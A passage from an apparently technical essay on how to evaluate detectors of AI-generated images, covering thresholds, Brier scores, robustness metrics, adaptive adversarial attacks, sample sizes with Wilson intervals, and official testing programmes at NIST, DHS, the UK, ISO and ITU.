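The rates mean little unless the tester fixes the threshold beforehand, on separate images. Mamede and colleagues chose theirs on a held-out validation set. NIST's plan for testing image detectors, *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025), requires each team to put its threshold in the name of the file it submits, but none of the plan's summary metrics uses that threshold. The metrics are AUROC, the equal error rate, the catch rate at a 10% false positive rate, and two Brier scores. On the example platform, a 10% false positive rate would mean 99,000 false alarms a day.

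The Brier scores are more useful for spotting a shift. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the detector's probability that an image is fake and the correct answer, which is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real image. For a real image, a probability of 0.1 gives a squared difference of 0.01, and a probability of 0.4 gives 0.16. NIST calculates the Brier score separately for real images and fakes, so a general rise in the detector's probabilities would show up even if it left AUROC unchanged.

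For the degraded versions, the tester should list the corruptions used in training and give a separate score for those left out of training. If the detector can decline to answer, the tester should also report its refusals on clean images, since a detector could avoid most errors by refusing every difficult file.

For the attacked versions, readers need to know the attacker's access, budget and effort. Effort includes the number of queries, surrogates and rounds of search, and whether the attacker could pick the best of several surrogates for each fake. Picking the best surrogate made a large difference in Mamede and colleagues' results. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against its budget, up to the point where the attack always succeeds. Showing a range of budgets is useful because two detectors that both fail completely at 8/255 may differ clearly at 1/255.

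A perturbation budget does not measure how bad the image looks. Without a separate measure of quality, an attack that smears a face beyond recognition could get the same score as one that nobody notices. Eddoubi and colleagues measured an average LPIPS distance from the originals of 0.09 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, where 0 means no difference. They decline to call any of their perturbations imperceptible, because a low distance is not evidence that people can't see the change. A tester who wants to make that claim has to ask people whether they can see it.

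### When two metrics disagree about the same detectors

The results on RAID, the set of ready-made attacked images, include a complete reversal. The table shows three detectors at an attack budget of 16/255. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the share of each detector's advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) that the attack removed.

| Detector | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Relative drop | Advantage lost |
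|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.66 | 25.0% | 59% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.3% | 64% |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.2% | 70% |

Of the three detectors, DDD has the highest AUROC under attack but also the largest relative drop, which Eddoubi and colleagues call the attack success rate. Its AUROC had further to fall because it was the highest before the attack. If the drop is instead calculated as a share of the AUROC above 0.5, the detectors rank in the same order as they do by AUROC under attack. Readers can calculate all of these figures from the AUROC before and after the attack, so those are the two numbers to publish.

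Attack success rate, usually defined as the share of correct verdicts that the attack overturns, can disagree with AUROC for another reason. Suppose detectors A and B both score every real image at 0.1 and use a threshold of 0.5. An attack lowers A's scores for all fakes from 0.6 to 0.4, while it lowers B's scores for half the fakes from 0.9 to 0.05 and leaves the other half at 0.9.

| Detector | Attack success rate | AUROC under attack |
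|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 50% |

B is more robust by success rate, but A is more robust by AUROC. A's failure is easier to repair, because a threshold of 0.3 would catch all the fakes again without flagging any real image. No threshold would do that for B, because it now scores half the fakes below every real image.

### Robust accuracy and robust ratio

Robust accuracy is the share of items that a detector still classifies correctly under attack. It ignores any change in score that stops short of the threshold. Lyu, Jin and Das (2024), in *Is it the model or the metric*, propose reporting a second number next to it:

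**Robust ratio = share of items for which |p(x + δ) − p(x)| ≤ b for every δ of length at most ε**

Here p is the probability that the detector assigns to its verdict, b is the largest change in that probability the tester will tolerate, and ε limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. Suppose two detectors both give a fake a probability of 0.95, and an attack lowers the first to 0.55 and the second to 0.93. Both verdicts are still correct, so both count towards robust accuracy. With b = 0.1, only the second counts towards the robust ratio. A slightly stronger attack would probably change the first detector's verdict.

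Lyu and colleagues attacked three small, older detectors with three standard methods. The detectors had similar robust accuracy, but their robust ratios differed, and the differences depended on the tolerance. The brief study did not test whether a higher ratio predicts better results under stronger attacks or under compression.

The ratio can't replace robust accuracy. A detector that gives every image a probability of 0.5 has a perfect robust ratio but is useless. A fake that moves from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as stable at b = 0.1, even though the verdict has changed. The ratio is also an optimistic estimate, like any result measured with attacks.

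### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive test assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They argue that surviving such an attacker is a bare minimum and does not suggest that the defence will survive later attackers.

A platform might recompress every upload at a random JPEG quality before scoring it. A standard attack computed on the detector alone may then fail because compression rounds away part of the perturbation. An adaptive tester attacks the whole system, including the compression. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the tester replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and averages the gradients over the JPEG qualities the platform might use. If this attack works, the standard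 attack's failure was not evidence of robustness. For the same reason, the attacked-then-degraded version needs two attacks, one that ignores the degradation and one that anticipates it.

The attacker in such a test does not have to know everything. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. A JPEG quality chosen at random for each upload meets both conditions, as long as the attacker knows the range. The detector's design fails the first condition, because replacing a leaked design means building another detector.

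Several of their checks can expose a broken attack:

- An attack with many rounds should beat one with a single step, and doubling the rounds should add nothing.
- An attack that follows the detector's gradients should beat one that sees only its scores. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading.
- Random noise of the same size should do worse than the attack, even with 10,000 tries per image.

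They also suggest testing any defence meant to be general against common corruptions and increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, which would cover both kinds of robustness in one evaluation. But they warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their list.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. A good score on RAID is therefore not enough to show that a detector is robust unless someone has also studied that detector and tried to break it.

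### How many images are enough?

Suppose a detector catches 30 of 100 attacked fakes. The true rate could easily be higher or lower, because another 100 fakes would give a different count. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

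| Fakes tested | Fakes caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 29% to 31% |

Measuring the false alarm rate takes even larger samples, because small rates matter so much. One false alarm on 100 real images gives an interval of about 0.2% to 5.4%, or about 1,750 to 54,000 false alarms a day on the example platform.

Small tests are common. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 systems, including commercial services, on 100 images. With 50 fakes, a catch rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 44%, so chance could explain the order of many neighbouring systems in such a ranking.

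Testing detectors on the same images makes them easier to compare, provided the tester publishes each detector's verdict on each image. Suppose detector A catches 30 of 100 fakes and B catches 40. If B catches everything A does and ten more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference (p = 0.002 in an exact test). If B catches 25 that A misses and A catches 15 that B misses, the totals are unchanged, but the difference could well be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15).

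Applying 75 corruptions to 100 fakes produces 7,500 verdicts, but the sample is still 100 fakes, because versions of the same image do not count as extra images. The sample is also 100 fakes for worst-of-grid scores, which reduce all the versions of an image to one result.

A larger sample does not make a weak attack stronger, either. Random trials can miss a failure that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

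### Official test programmes

Official testing of deepfake detectors is at an early stage. NIST's *PREP0003810 Job Description* (2026), for a research post on real-time deepfakes, states that there are no well-established metrics, tests or standards for measuring how well detection products counter real threats.

NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, updated in August 2026, describes planned guidelines and a practice kit that will teach forensic examiners to test detectors on footage as poor as what they handle at work. The project scores detectors with the ROC curve and the area under it (AUROC), which do not depend on a threshold, so an examiner who must give a court an error rate will need a further measurement. NIST's *GenAI* page on deepfakes describes a separate benchmark of synthetic people that includes attacked images human judges still find realistic. NIST also plans an image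 challenge in which some teams generate pictures and others try to detect them, which was still listed as upcoming in October 2026.

The US Department of Homeland Security tests deepfake detection alongside identity checks and selfie matching in a programme called RIVR-2. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the department plans to publish named results in the next round.

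In February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced an evaluation framework built around sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. The government had just funded a four-day challenge in which more than 350 participants had to identify real, fake and partly manipulated media. *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, which the government published two weeks later, says the framework's results will set new standards for industry once complete.

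Two international standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 26655, a working draft, covers testing and reporting of "deepfake attack detection" in biometric systems. "Attack" in that title means using a deepfake against the biometric system, not a perturbation aimed at the detector. ITU's *Security evaluation methodology for DeepFake detection model*, planned for early 2028, covers attacks on the detector itself.

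The table shows what the published descriptions cover.

| Programme | Ordinary corruptions | Attacks on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| NIST image detector plan, 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST forensic guidelines | Blur, video compression, low-bitrate and reposted footage | "Anti-forensics filters", with no optimised attack described |
| NIST deepfake benchmark, 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes, but without the method or the attacker's access |
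| UK framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 26655 | Not mentioned in its scope | Not mentioned in its scope |
| ITU methodology | Not among the listed threats | Adversarial manipulation, poisoned training data, model theft and backdoors |

According to these descriptions, corruptions and attacks are mostly tested in different programmes, with different images and metrics, though detailed test plans may go further. A detector could go through NIST's forensic tests and its deepfake benchmark without anyone measuring how it handles a fake that a forger has perturbed and a platform has then compressed.
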